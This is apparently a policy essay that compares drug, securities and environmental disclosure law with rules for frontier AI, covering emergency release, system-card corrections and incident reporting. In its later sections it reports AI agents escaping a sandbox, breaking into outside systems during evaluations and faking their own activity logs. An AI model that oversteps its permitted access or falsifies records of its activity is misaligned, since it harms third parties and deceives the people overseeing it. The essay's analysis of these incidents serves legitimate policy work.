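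Accidental disclosure needs a different rule for frontier AI than for securities. When a company accidentally reveals its earnings to some investors, telling everyone within a day repairs most of the unfairness. If a developer accidentally emails a customer a working method for disabling its model's safeguards, publishing the method would multiply the damage. The developer should have to tell the regulator within 24 hours, fix the weakness if it can, and publish the details only when they no longer help an attacker.

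## 2004 to 2020: shortened review in emergencies

Patients with a fatal disease can die while regulators wait for complete evidence about a drug. US law lets some drugs reach patients on less evidence than approval normally requires, as long as someone keeps collecting the rest. Environmental agencies can also shorten their reviews in an emergency. Both exceptions depend on who decides that a situation is urgent and what the agency or company must still do afterward.

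### Accelerated approval

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, when people with AIDS were pressing for faster access to new drugs. A company normally has to show that a drug helps patients live longer or feel better. For a serious disease, accelerated approval lets the company instead show an effect on a surrogate marker, such as tumor size, if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if they fail.

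The early evidence often comes from small trials. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* (Wallach, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2021) examined 32 uses of drugs that the FDA approved this way between 2009 and 2018. The main trials before approval had a median of 164 participants, compared with 520 for the confirmatory trials. The FDA had converted 19 of the 32 to regular approval.

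*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 cancer drugs after accelerated approval. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them, mostly by adding warnings, and the first action came a median of 2.2 years after approval. The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval, so it can't show that the faster route caused the problems. Safety actions were more common for drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses (12 of 13, against 24 of 39), probably because researchers who look for harm are more likely to find it.

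Confirmatory trials can also produce results years after approval. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 because its maker contested the withdrawal. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

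### Emergency use authorization

An emergency use authorization (EUA) lets people use a product that the FDA has not approved. Congress created this power for military emergencies and extended it in 2004 to domestic and public health emergencies, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Emergency use of medical products*.

The procedure, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360bbb–3* (2021), separates the emergency from the product. First, the Secretary of Homeland Security, Defense, or Health and Human Services usually determines that an emergency exists or is a significant possibility. The health secretary then declares that it justifies emergency authorizations, and publishes the declaration. Only after that can the FDA authorize a particular drug, vaccine or device. It must conclude that:

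- it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective";
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks;
- no adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

Ordinary approval requires substantial evidence from well-controlled studies, whereas an EUA takes such studies into account only if they are available.

Short fact sheets for doctors and patients replace the full label. They describe the known benefits and risks, and "the extent to which such benefits and risks are unknown". Patients also learn that they may refuse the product. The FDA sets conditions for reporting side effects and can restrict who may distribute or administer the product.

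The FDA must publish its reasons for each authorization and review it periodically, and may revoke it if the evidence no longer supports it. After a year, the FDA must explain to the company in writing what still prevents approval. However, an authorization has no fixed expiry date and can continue for as long as the declaration that permits it. The declaration for COVID-19 outlasted the public health emergency, which ended in May 2023.

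### Hydroxychloroquine and the first COVID-19 vaccine

The FDA used this power very differently at the beginning and end of 2020.

| Step | Hydroxychloroquine | Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| FDA publishes the evidence it expects | No specific standard | 6 October 2020 |
| Request for authorization | 28 March 2020 | 20 November 2020 |
| FDA posts its analysis for a public meeting | No meeting | 8 December 2020 |
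| Outside advisers meet in public | No meeting | 10 December 2020 |
| Authorization | 28 March 2020 | 11 December 2020 |
| Outcome | Revoked 15 June 2020 | Full approval 23 August 2021 |

A federal agency that develops and buys emergency medicines requested authorization for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted in public, and the FDA granted it the same day. The patient evidence was mainly a brief report on 100 people in China, with an unspecified comparison group, and a French study of 20 people without random assignment. The FDA limited the authorization to hospitalized patients who could not join a clinical trial. *FDA Seeks to Restore Credibility with EUA Revocation for HCQ* (Wechsler, 2020) reports that medical authorities still criticized the lack of evidence.

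The FDA revoked the authorization 79 days later. Its memorandum (FDA, 2020) cited new randomized trials, including a large one that found no reduction in deaths, and reports of serious heart problems. The FDA had also reexamined the laboratory studies it relied on in March and found that they had compared the wrong measures of drug concentration, and that the authorized doses were unlikely to affect the virus. A few more days of review might have caught that mistake. The revocation had limited effect because hydroxychloroquine remained on sale for its approved uses and doctors could still prescribe it.

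For vaccines, the FDA announced its standard before any company applied. It called for trials to follow participants for a median of at least two months after their last dose, long enough to catch most side effects, which usually begin within about six weeks. Krause and Gruber (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, argued that public confidence would depend on how rigorous such criteria were. The standard made an authorization before the November election unlikely. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) cites reports that the White House had blocked the standard, and Roll Call quotes Trump calling it "just another political hit job". Some of the FDA's outside advisers thought two months was too short, according to an FDA summary (2020).

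The FDA published its analysis of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine online two days before the advisers met (Oakes 2020, *VRBPAC to hear of high*). Inside Precision Medicine reported an efficacy of 95%, with COVID-19 in eight participants who received the vaccine and 162 who received a placebo. The advisers voted 17–4 in favor, with one abstention. Monitoring later revealed a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, which the trial of about 44,000 people had been too small to detect. The FDA added a warning about it to the fact sheets in June 2021.

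An emergency evidently allows more scrutiny than hydroxychloroquine received in March. The vaccine review took only 21 days from request to authorization, yet it included a standard set in advance, a published analysis and a public meeting. The two cases are not fully comparable, because hydroxychloroquine was an old drug with familiar side effects and its patients were already in the hospital, while the vaccine was new and intended for healthy people.

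### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Fixed deadlines can speed up review outside emergencies too, but they may lead reviewers to rush as the deadline nears. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and the agency has promised to decide most applications by a target date. By 2008, it aimed to decide 90% of ordinary applications within ten months, and priority ones within six. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

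In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that 14% of drugs approved in the two months before a deadline needed a severe warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of other drugs.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these figures. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton added that the agency approved the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then admitted missing four or five severe warnings but said that many warnings were missing from the FDA's own records too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected rates as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others.

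Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few would change the result noticeably. The dispute continued after Carpenter and other colleagues published a follow-up study in 2012. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study contained data errors and left out other factors that could explain the pattern. A deadline effect is plausible, but this evidence is too disputed to show how large it is.

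An AI regulator with 20 days to read a safety report might approve it on day 19 to meet its target. Letting the regulator extend the review to resolve a specific question, as the 1938 drug law did, would reduce the pressure to do so.

### Emergencies in environmental review

The 1978 NEPA regulations let an agency that had agreed on "alternative arrangements" with the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) act in an emergency before finishing an environmental impact statement. The exception covered only what was necessary to control the emergency's immediate effects. For example, an agency could repair a failing dam at once but still had to review a plan to enlarge the dam.

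In January 2008, CEQ approved such arrangements for Navy sonar exercises off Southern California, after a court had restricted the exercises to protect whales. A federal appeals court doubted that this was an emergency, because the Navy had planned the exercises long in advance. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged, but it ruled on other grounds and did not decide what counts as an emergency.

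President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, although US oil production was near a record high. In April, the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures for oil, gas, coal, uranium and certain other energy and mineral projects. Under these procedures, the department aims to complete an environmental assessment in about 14 days and a full impact statement in about 28 days. The statutory limits are one year and two years. The department approved the first project, a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah, after an 11-day review.

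Some eligible projects would produce nothing for years, so taking another few months to review them probably wouldn't worsen any emergency. A broad declaration can turn an exception into the usual procedure for a whole industry. The EUA's requirement to judge each product separately is a better safeguard, though it did little in the case of hydroxychloroquine.

### The EU's interim report

The EU Code of Practice lets developers deliver a Model Report up to 15 business days late, even without an emergency. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), states the purpose as "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model". A developer that launches on a Monday could send the AI Office an interim report and deliver the full one three weeks later. The same allowance applies to updated reports.

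In the interim report, the company must describe its safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for release would fail, and how it decided to proceed, so that the regulator has something specific to check. For example, if the company's justification depends on a filter that blocks requests about biological weapons, news that users can bypass the filter would undermine that justification.

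Since the company must still finish its risk assessment before release, the allowance is much narrower than an EUA, which permits use while important evidence is still missing. But that requirement also weakens the reason for the allowance. Once the tests are finished, the company could send the results in rough form on launch day and tidy up the written report afterward. A better rule would require the results at launch and allow delay only for the explanation.

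### When an AI release is urgent

Cyber defense is the most convincing case for a shorter report. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in hospital software, and a developer's unreleased model can find and repair such flaws. Waiting three weeks could leave hospitals exposed. But the ability that makes the model useful to defenders also makes it dangerous. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview led the White House to consider government review of such models before release. The urgency and the danger may both be reasons to give a model to defenders first, rather than to everyone.

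It is also unclear how often a shorter report would save time. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview on the day it announced the defensive program. California requires only a summary and imposes no waiting period, so once a developer has finished its tests, an emergency exception would save it perhaps a day or two of writing. An exception would matter more under a law that required a wait or a fixed set of tests.

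Under such a law, a developer should not be able to declare its own emergency. A public official, such as the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, could declare one by naming the threat and publishing the reasons, without secret details. The declaration could expire after 30 days unless the official renewed it. A different body, independent of whoever wants the model released, should then decide whether a particular model qualifies. In the hydroxychloroquine case, the agency that requested the authorization and the agency that granted it belonged to the same department.

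The short report could be modeled on the EUA fact sheet. It would give the main known dangers, the safeguards and the permitted users, and list the tests that the developer had not finished. That list may be the most useful part, because without it a hospital could assume that an unfinished test had gone well.

The developer should also have to start the remaining tests before the emergency release, as the FDA can now require for confirmatory trials. Permission to supply the model would end automatically if the developer did not submit the full report within, say, 15 business days, unless the regulator granted an extension. This would avoid the problem with Makena, a drug that the FDA had to act to remove after it failed its trial. Automatic expiry works only if the developer hosts the model and can cut off access, so releases of downloadable weights should not qualify for emergency release.

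### Whether competition is an emergency

A developer might argue that a rival's release also creates urgency. If a similar model is already public, releasing another may add little danger, and delay could let a less careful company take the market. Similarly, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones, but only after OpenAI confirmed that the risks had changed, publicly announced the adjustment and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

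The argument has some merit as a claim about added risk, but it doesn't show that there is an emergency. A rival's model may lack the dangerous ability that the new one has, and the developer can learn this only by testing. If the two models are equally dangerous, the developer can make that case in an ordinary report.

The FDA can grant an emergency use authorization only if no adequate alternative is available. A rival's release usually gives customers an alternative, so a second model is less urgent for them, even if it feels more urgent to the company selling it. Waiting mainly hurts the developer, but a missed danger may harm people who use neither product. When vaccine makers were racing each other, the FDA held Moderna's vaccine to the same two-month standard as Pfizer's and authorized it a week later.

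Leading developers also release models so often that, if competition counted as an emergency, the emergency would almost never end. One company could cite its rival's launch to justify a short report, and the rival could then cite that company's release to justify a short report of its own. Competition between countries raises the same problem, since a government could invoke it for years without identifying a specific harm from a three-week delay.

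A rival's release can still cause a real emergency. If criminals used the rival's model to break into hospitals, an official could declare an emergency because of the attacks. Any developer whose model could help stop the attacks, including the rival, could then use the shorter report.

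## 2007: warnings added to drug labels after approval

Even after a careful FDA review, some of a drug's dangers appear only once millions of people have taken it. Companies must therefore keep a drug's label up to date for as long as they sell it. In 2007, after a long negotiation over the label of the painkiller Vioxx, Congress let the FDA order label changes on a fixed timetable. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to report some accidents, but none clearly requires a developer to correct a system card when it learns that a released model is more dangerous than the card suggests.

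### What a trial can miss

Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), so they are far too small to find a rare harm.

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 patients. Each patient has a 0.9999 chance of escaping it, so the chance that *n* patients all escape is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that figure has to fall to 0.05:

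*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

The company would need about 30,000 patients taking the drug. With 1,000 patients, it would have only about a 10% chance of seeing a single case.

Harms that resemble common illnesses are even harder to detect, because a heart attack caused by a drug looks like any other. If 1% of patients would have a heart attack anyway and the drug raises that to 1.1%, a trial would need about 163,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If 20 million people took the drug, that increase would cause 20,000 extra heart attacks.

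Trials also test drugs on selected patients, while doctors may prescribe them to anyone. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of cisapride, which the FDA approved for nighttime heartburn. Many pediatricians prescribed it to infants with reflux, and 24 of those infants reportedly died.

AI developers can run far more tests than drug companies can, because each test costs little and needs no patient. Their greater difficulty is choosing tests that resemble real use. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos 5 before release but acknowledged that it had not learned from the review how the model would behave in the break-ins of 2026. It had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted systems, and repeating the old tests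 30,000 times would not have covered that situation.

### From a side effect to a new warning

A drug company must tell the FDA about any serious and unexpected side effect within 15 calendar days of first learning of it (eCFR). The rule took effect in August 1985 (FDA 1985). The company must report even if it doubts that its drug was responsible. It must also investigate and send any new information within another 15 days.

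These reports depend on someone noticing the problem. Doctors generally have no duty to report side effects, and Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10% reach the FDA's voluntary system. Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic (2015) examined more than 1.6 million reports and found that companies submitted about 10% after the deadline, with delays more common when the patient had died.

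The company normally needs the FDA's approval for a significant label change. But when evidence points to a new danger, the "changes being effected" rule lets it add or strengthen a warning as soon as it sends the new text to the agency. The FDA can reject the change afterward. The FDA (2008) limited this exception to newly acquired information and required sufficient evidence that the drug causes the harm. A new analysis of old data can count as newly acquired information. The company must still wait for approval to weaken a warning.

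Before 2007, the FDA had no comparable way to force a change on a company that resisted. It can now do so in five steps:

1. The FDA notifies the company of new safety information that it thinks belongs on the label.
2. The company has 30 days to propose a change or explain why none is needed.
3. If they disagree, they have up to 30 days to discuss it, unless the FDA extends the talks.
4. The FDA has 15 days after the talks end to order a change.
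5. The company has 15 days to submit the new label, or five days to appeal.

Without an extension or an appeal, the process takes at most 90 days, and the FDA can shorten it to protect public health. The 2007 law also required the FDA to build a system for searching insurance and medical records for side effects, so that the agency would depend less on doctors' reports.

### The two years before Vioxx's label changed

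Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999. In March 2000, it received the results of a trial that compared the drug with naproxen, an older painkiller. About 4,000 patients took each drug. Twenty of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

The FDA's outside advisers discussed the results in February 2001, and that October the agency proposed a label with a cardiovascular warning. Merck objected to the wording. In April 2002 they agreed on a label that put the heart-attack results under "Precautions", a less prominent heading than "Warnings". Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, told senators in 2005 that the agency had to negotiate because it could not dictate a label's wording. It could have tried to take Vioxx off the market, but that would have been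 a drastic response to a disagreement over wording.

Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those on a placebo. By then, about 20 million Americans had taken the drug. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues (2005) estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

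The 2007 timetable would probably have shortened the six months between the FDA's proposal and the new label. It might not have shortened the first 19 months, when the agency was still deciding what to ask for, because the timetable starts only when the FDA notifies the company. A clearer warning would have prevented only some of the harm, since many doctors might have kept prescribing the drug.

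### Who has to act first

If both the company and the FDA can start a label change, each may wait for the other. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, and some of it entered an artery. The label warned of this danger but did not tell doctors to avoid the riskier injection method the clinic had used. Wyeth argued that she could not sue over a label the FDA had approved.

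The Court ruled 6–3 for Levine. It held that the company is always responsible for its label, and that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning under the "changes being effected" rule. At least 20 earlier patients had lost limbs in the same way. The dissenters thought that juries, which see only the injured patient, should not second-guess an agency that also considers the patients a drug helps.

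Wyeth could have won with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused a stronger warning. The Court clarified that standard in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), in which more than 500 patients had sued Merck over thighbone fractures they blamed on its osteoporosis drug Fosamax. Merck had proposed a warning about "stress fractures" in 2008, and the FDA had rejected its text. The Court held that a company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve one. A judge decides whether the company has shown this.

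The same approach suits AI because the developer usually learns about a fault first. If it reports an incident to a state office and gets no reply, it should not take that as permission to leave its system card unchanged. California does not approve system cards, so a developer there has even less reason than a drug company to wait for the regulator.

Generic drugs are an exception that could matter for open models. Generic makers must copy the original manufacturer's label, so the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that patients could not sue them for failing to add a warning. The FDA (2013) proposed letting generic makers strengthen warnings on their own but dropped the plan in 2018. A company that hosts a copy of another developer's released model could also learn of a danger before the developer does, and it should be free to warn its customers without waiting.

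### How many drugs acquire serious warnings

Lasser and colleagues measured how often serious dangers emerge after a drug is approved. They searched 26 annual editions of a standard reference book of drug labels for new black box warnings, the FDA's most prominent kind, and counted drugs that companies withdrew for safety reasons. Of 548 drugs approved from 1975 to 1999, 56 (about 10%) received such a warning or left the market.

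That figure understates the long-term risk, because some of the drugs had been on sale for only a year or two. After adjusting for this, Lasser and colleagues estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of receiving a black box warning or being withdrawn within 25 years. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of a drug's introduction, while half of all withdrawals and new black box warnings combined came within seven years.

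Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) examined 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them for a median of 11.7 years. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 32% of the drugs had at least one serious safety event. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 FDA safety communications and three withdrawals. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. The 32% figure is higher than Lasser's partly because Downing's team also counted safety communications, which can be about less serious risks.

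Downing and colleagues also found more safety events among drugs that the FDA had approved close to a deadline. This adds some support to Carpenter and his co-authors' disputed finding about rushed reviews, though drugs whose reviews last until the deadline may simply be harder to judge.

Lasser's group later extended its study to 748 drugs approved through 2009. Half of the black box warnings in the extended study came after more than 12 years on the market, according to The Hospitalist. Researchers find more late warnings when they follow drugs for longer. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports 26.7 warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after a 1992 law sped up FDA reviews, compared with 21.2 before it. The faster reviews may have missed more dangers, but the FDA may also have become better at finding them or quicker to warn.

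A label can also stay incomplete after the danger is known. Lasser and colleagues found that timolol, a heart drug, received a black box warning about stopping treatment suddenly in 1983. Two similar drugs received it in 1985 and 1987, and three more similar drugs still had no such warning in 2000. An AI developer that finds a serious fault in one model should therefore test its other models for the same fault.

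These delays don't apply directly to AI. A popular model can reach hundreds of millions of people within weeks, so rare failures may appear much sooner. But a developer may replace the model within months, before anyone has studied it for long, and its successor could have the same faults.

### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

From January 2027, New York will require most incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer that has 24 hours to warn the police of an imminent danger, and does so, must still report to New York's new AI office within 72 hours. The EU Code of Practice sets different deadlines for different harms.

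| | Drug side effects | California | New York, from 2027 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| When it starts | Company first receives the information | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
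| New information | Follow-up required within 15 days | Amendment optional | Amendment optional | Updates required at least every four weeks until resolved |
| What the public sees | Searchable database of reports | Yearly totals from 2027 | Yearly totals from 2028 | No routine publication |

New York's rule gives a developer less control over its deadline than the SEC's cyberattack rule does, because the developer cannot gain time by delaying its decision once the facts are reasonably clear. The new office can also issue regulations requiring more information after an incident, which could make follow-up reports mandatory.

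However, a short deadline achieves little if the law covers few incidents. California's emergency office concluded that the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law also expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies only when a model deceives its developer during a test designed to elicit that deception.

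OpenAI was testing hacking skills, and Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The attack could therefore arguably have been reportable if it demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". An official told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, but a developer should not have to resolve whether an incident increased catastrophic risk before it knows whether to file. Drug companies don't face the equivalent problem, because they must report serious, unexpected side effects before anyone has established the cause.

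Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called for a stronger version in August 2026. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect the company's lead by making it harder for others to compete. Requiring more incident reports would probably hinder competitors less than most rules would, since a company with no incidents has little to file.

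### What Anthropic disclosed, and when

Anthropic's disclosures of its own models' break-ins show that a first report can be prompt but incomplete. The dates come mainly from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its September follow-up.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
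| April | The earliest of the other three incidents begins |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role in the Hugging Face attack |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts checking its own tests and stops its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies the affected organizations |
| 30 July | It publishes its first report |
| August | It finds the January incident |
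| 31 August | It describes changes to its testing and monitoring |
| 9 September | It discloses the January incident and revises its explanation |

Anthropic published its first report six days after identifying the incidents, well within California's 15-day deadline, although the law probably did not require a report. But the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the break-ins either. Deadlines that run from discovery do not prevent this kind of delay, and a developer that rarely checks its records may even have fewer reports to file.

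The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. This is similar to the FDA's searches of medical records, except that Anthropic's search was voluntary. A law could require developers to search records of high-risk tests regularly, so that finding incidents depends less on another company reporting a problem.

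Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and suggested that the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless. It wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed, and blamed its wish to disclose quickly.

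The two reports, 41 days apart, are a good argument for compulsory follow-ups. If Anthropic had waited for the full analysis, the public would have heard nothing until September. But without the second report, readers would have been left with the July explanation, which the company no longer believed. California's and New York's current rules do not require a developer to follow up its first report of an incident.

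### Correcting the system card

The September report also contained information that belongs in a warning. Anthropic judged the models' behavior more severe than any similar behavior in its system cards. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A company choosing a model to run unsupervised would want those figures, and might look for them in the system card rather than a blog post about incidents.

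SB 53 did not require new transparency reports, because Anthropic had learned more about the models but had not changed them. Its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk might cover an outdated system card if the developer keeps promoting it, but the statute does not require anyone to correct a report that was accurate when published. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing findings beyond its system cards, with criteria for what to report and when.

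A rule based on drug labels would require the developer to add a dated correction to the system card once it has reasonable evidence that a statement about risk is materially wrong. If the developer refused, the regulator could order the correction on a timetable shorter than 90 days. As with drugs, the developer could strengthen a warning at once, but would have to notify the regulator before weakening one.

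Such a rule would need a fairly high threshold, because readers ignore warnings when there are too many. AI developers can at least test the cause of a problem faster than drug companies can. Anthropic restarted its models from points in the original transcripts, changed the evidence they saw, and checked whether they still attacked. A drug company can't repeat a patient's treatment under slightly different conditions to see whether the heart attack still happens.

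Developers can also act much faster than drug companies on what they learn. After Merck changed Vioxx's label, doctors still had to read it and decide whether to change their prescriptions. The developer of a hosted model can add a filter for every user the same afternoon it finds a problem. If the details would help attackers, it might reasonably add the filter before publishing them. But it should publish the warning afterward, because customers would otherwise not learn that the model's past work for them may be faulty, and other developers' models may have the same fault.

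A drug company can ask pharmacies to return unsold pills, but a developer that releases open weights cannot recall downloaded copies and may not know who has them. If a danger is found after release, a warning may be almost all the developer can offer. It should therefore keep an up-to-date list of known dangers wherever it publishes the weights, and leave the list online after it stops offering the model.

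## Remedies for late or missing disclosure

The penalty for missing a disclosure deadline varies greatly by field. A company that sells unregistered shares may have to refund every buyer. A federal agency that skips an environmental review pays no fine, and at worst a court voids its decision and makes it start again.

| | Securities | Drugs | Environmental review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document missing | Refunds to buyers; injunction | Seizure; injunction; prosecution | Court may void the decision or halt the project |
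| Document false or incomplete | Buyers recover losses; stop order | Same federal powers; suits by injured patients | Court sends the study back and may void the decision |
| Document late | Loss of short-form registration | Fines for late trial results and label changes | Court may void a decision made without it |
| Who may sue | SEC and investors | Federal government; patients under state law | Anyone the project would concretely harm |

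### Refunds and injunctions for investors

Under section 12(a)(1) of the Securities Act, anyone who buys shares sold in violation of section 5 can return them for the purchase price plus interest, minus any dividends. The buyer doesn't have to show that the seller lied, or that a registration statement would have changed the decision to buy. If an investor pays $10,000 for unregistered shares and a market slump cuts their value to $4,000, the seller still owes $10,000. If the shares rise instead, the investor can keep them. Buyers have only a year to sue, but during that year the seller bears the whole risk of a fall in price.

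Section 11 applies when a registration statement contained a material falsehood or omission when it took effect. Buyers can recover roughly the difference between what they paid and what the shares are worth when they sue. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably. Defendants can subtract any part of the loss that they prove had another cause, so they may owe less for a false registration statement than for failing to file one.

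The SEC can also go to court before a sale is complete. The messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion in 2018 by selling 175 investors the right to a future digital currency, the Gram. It had not registered the sale, and it expected the buyers to resell their Grams to the public. The SEC sued in October 2019, about three weeks before the planned delivery. In March 2020, Judge Kevin Castel treated the original sale and the expected resales as a single public offering and barred Telegram from delivering any Grams. Telegram abandoned the project, agreed to return more than $1.2 billion and paid an $18.5 million penalty. The public never got the chance to buy Grams without the required disclosure, mainly because the SEC acted before Telegram delivered them.

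Late periodic reports don't require a lawsuit, because the company automatically loses short-form registration for about a year.

### Seizures, fines and suits over drugs

The FDA can ask a federal court to seize an unapproved drug or to order a company to stop selling it. Selling one is also a crime. In *United States v. Park* (1975), a food-safety case under the same statute, the Supreme Court held that executives who had the authority to prevent a violation can be guilty even if they didn't know about it. None of the state AI laws makes executives personally liable in this way.

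A company that continues to ignore an order to change a label after a written notice can be fined $250,000 for the first 30 days. The fine doubles every 30 days after that, up to $1 million per period and $10 million in one proceeding.

Patients cannot sue to enforce the federal drug statute, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckman* (2001) that they cannot sue a company under state law for deceiving the FDA. But they can sue under state law for failure to warn, as Diana Levine did. These suits can cost far more than the fines. In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits over Vioxx, without admitting fault.

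A failure-to-warn suit comes too late to prevent the first injuries, and the patient must prove that the drug caused the harm. But the suit gives the company a reason to correct its label before the regulator asks.

### When a court finds an environmental study inadequate

NEPA contains no penalties and no provision on who may sue. Opponents of a project sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law on challenging federal decisions, and must show that the project would harm them concretely. If they win, the judge returns the decision to the agency for further study (remand). The judge may also void the decision in the meantime (vacatur), after weighing the seriousness of the agency's mistake against the disruption vacatur would cause.

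Stopping the project itself usually takes an injunction, and the Supreme Court has made injunctions harder to get. Some courts used to grant a preliminary injunction if irreparable harm was possible. In *Winter* (2008), the Navy sonar case, the Court required opponents to show that the harm was likely and gave heavy weight to the Navy's need for realistic training.

*Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) concerned alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive a weedkiller. The Agriculture Department had allowed farmers to plant it without an environmental impact statement. A lower court voided that decision and banned almost all new planting until the department finished the statement. The Supreme Court overturned the ban 7–1. It held that judges may not presume that a NEPA violation justifies an injunction, and must apply the ordinary test of irreparable harm, the balance of hardships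 and the public interest.

In February 2017, the Army Corps of Engineers let the Dakota Access oil pipeline cross under Lake Oahe, close to the Standing Rock Sioux reservation, after only a short environmental assessment. Oil began to flow that June. Two weeks later, Judge James Boasberg found the assessment inadequate but left the permit in force while the Corps did more work. In 2020, he ordered a full environmental impact statement, voided the permit, and told the company to empty the pipeline within 30 days.

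An appeals court suspended the shutdown before the deadline. In January 2021, it agreed with Boasberg that the Corps had broken the law and that the permit was void, but reversed his shutdown order because he had not made the findings that *Monsanto* requires. That May, he declined to issue a new order because the tribes had not shown that irreparable harm was likely. The Corps published a draft EIS in September 2023, after the pipeline had been carrying oil for more than six years.

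*Seven County* (2025) weakened vacatur too. The Supreme Court wrote that a flawed EIS does not necessarily require a court to void the approval, at least if there is no reason to think a better study would have changed the agency's decision. It is hard to prove that a better study would have done so, because agencies do these studies partly to find out what nobody yet knows.

### Fines that went uncollected

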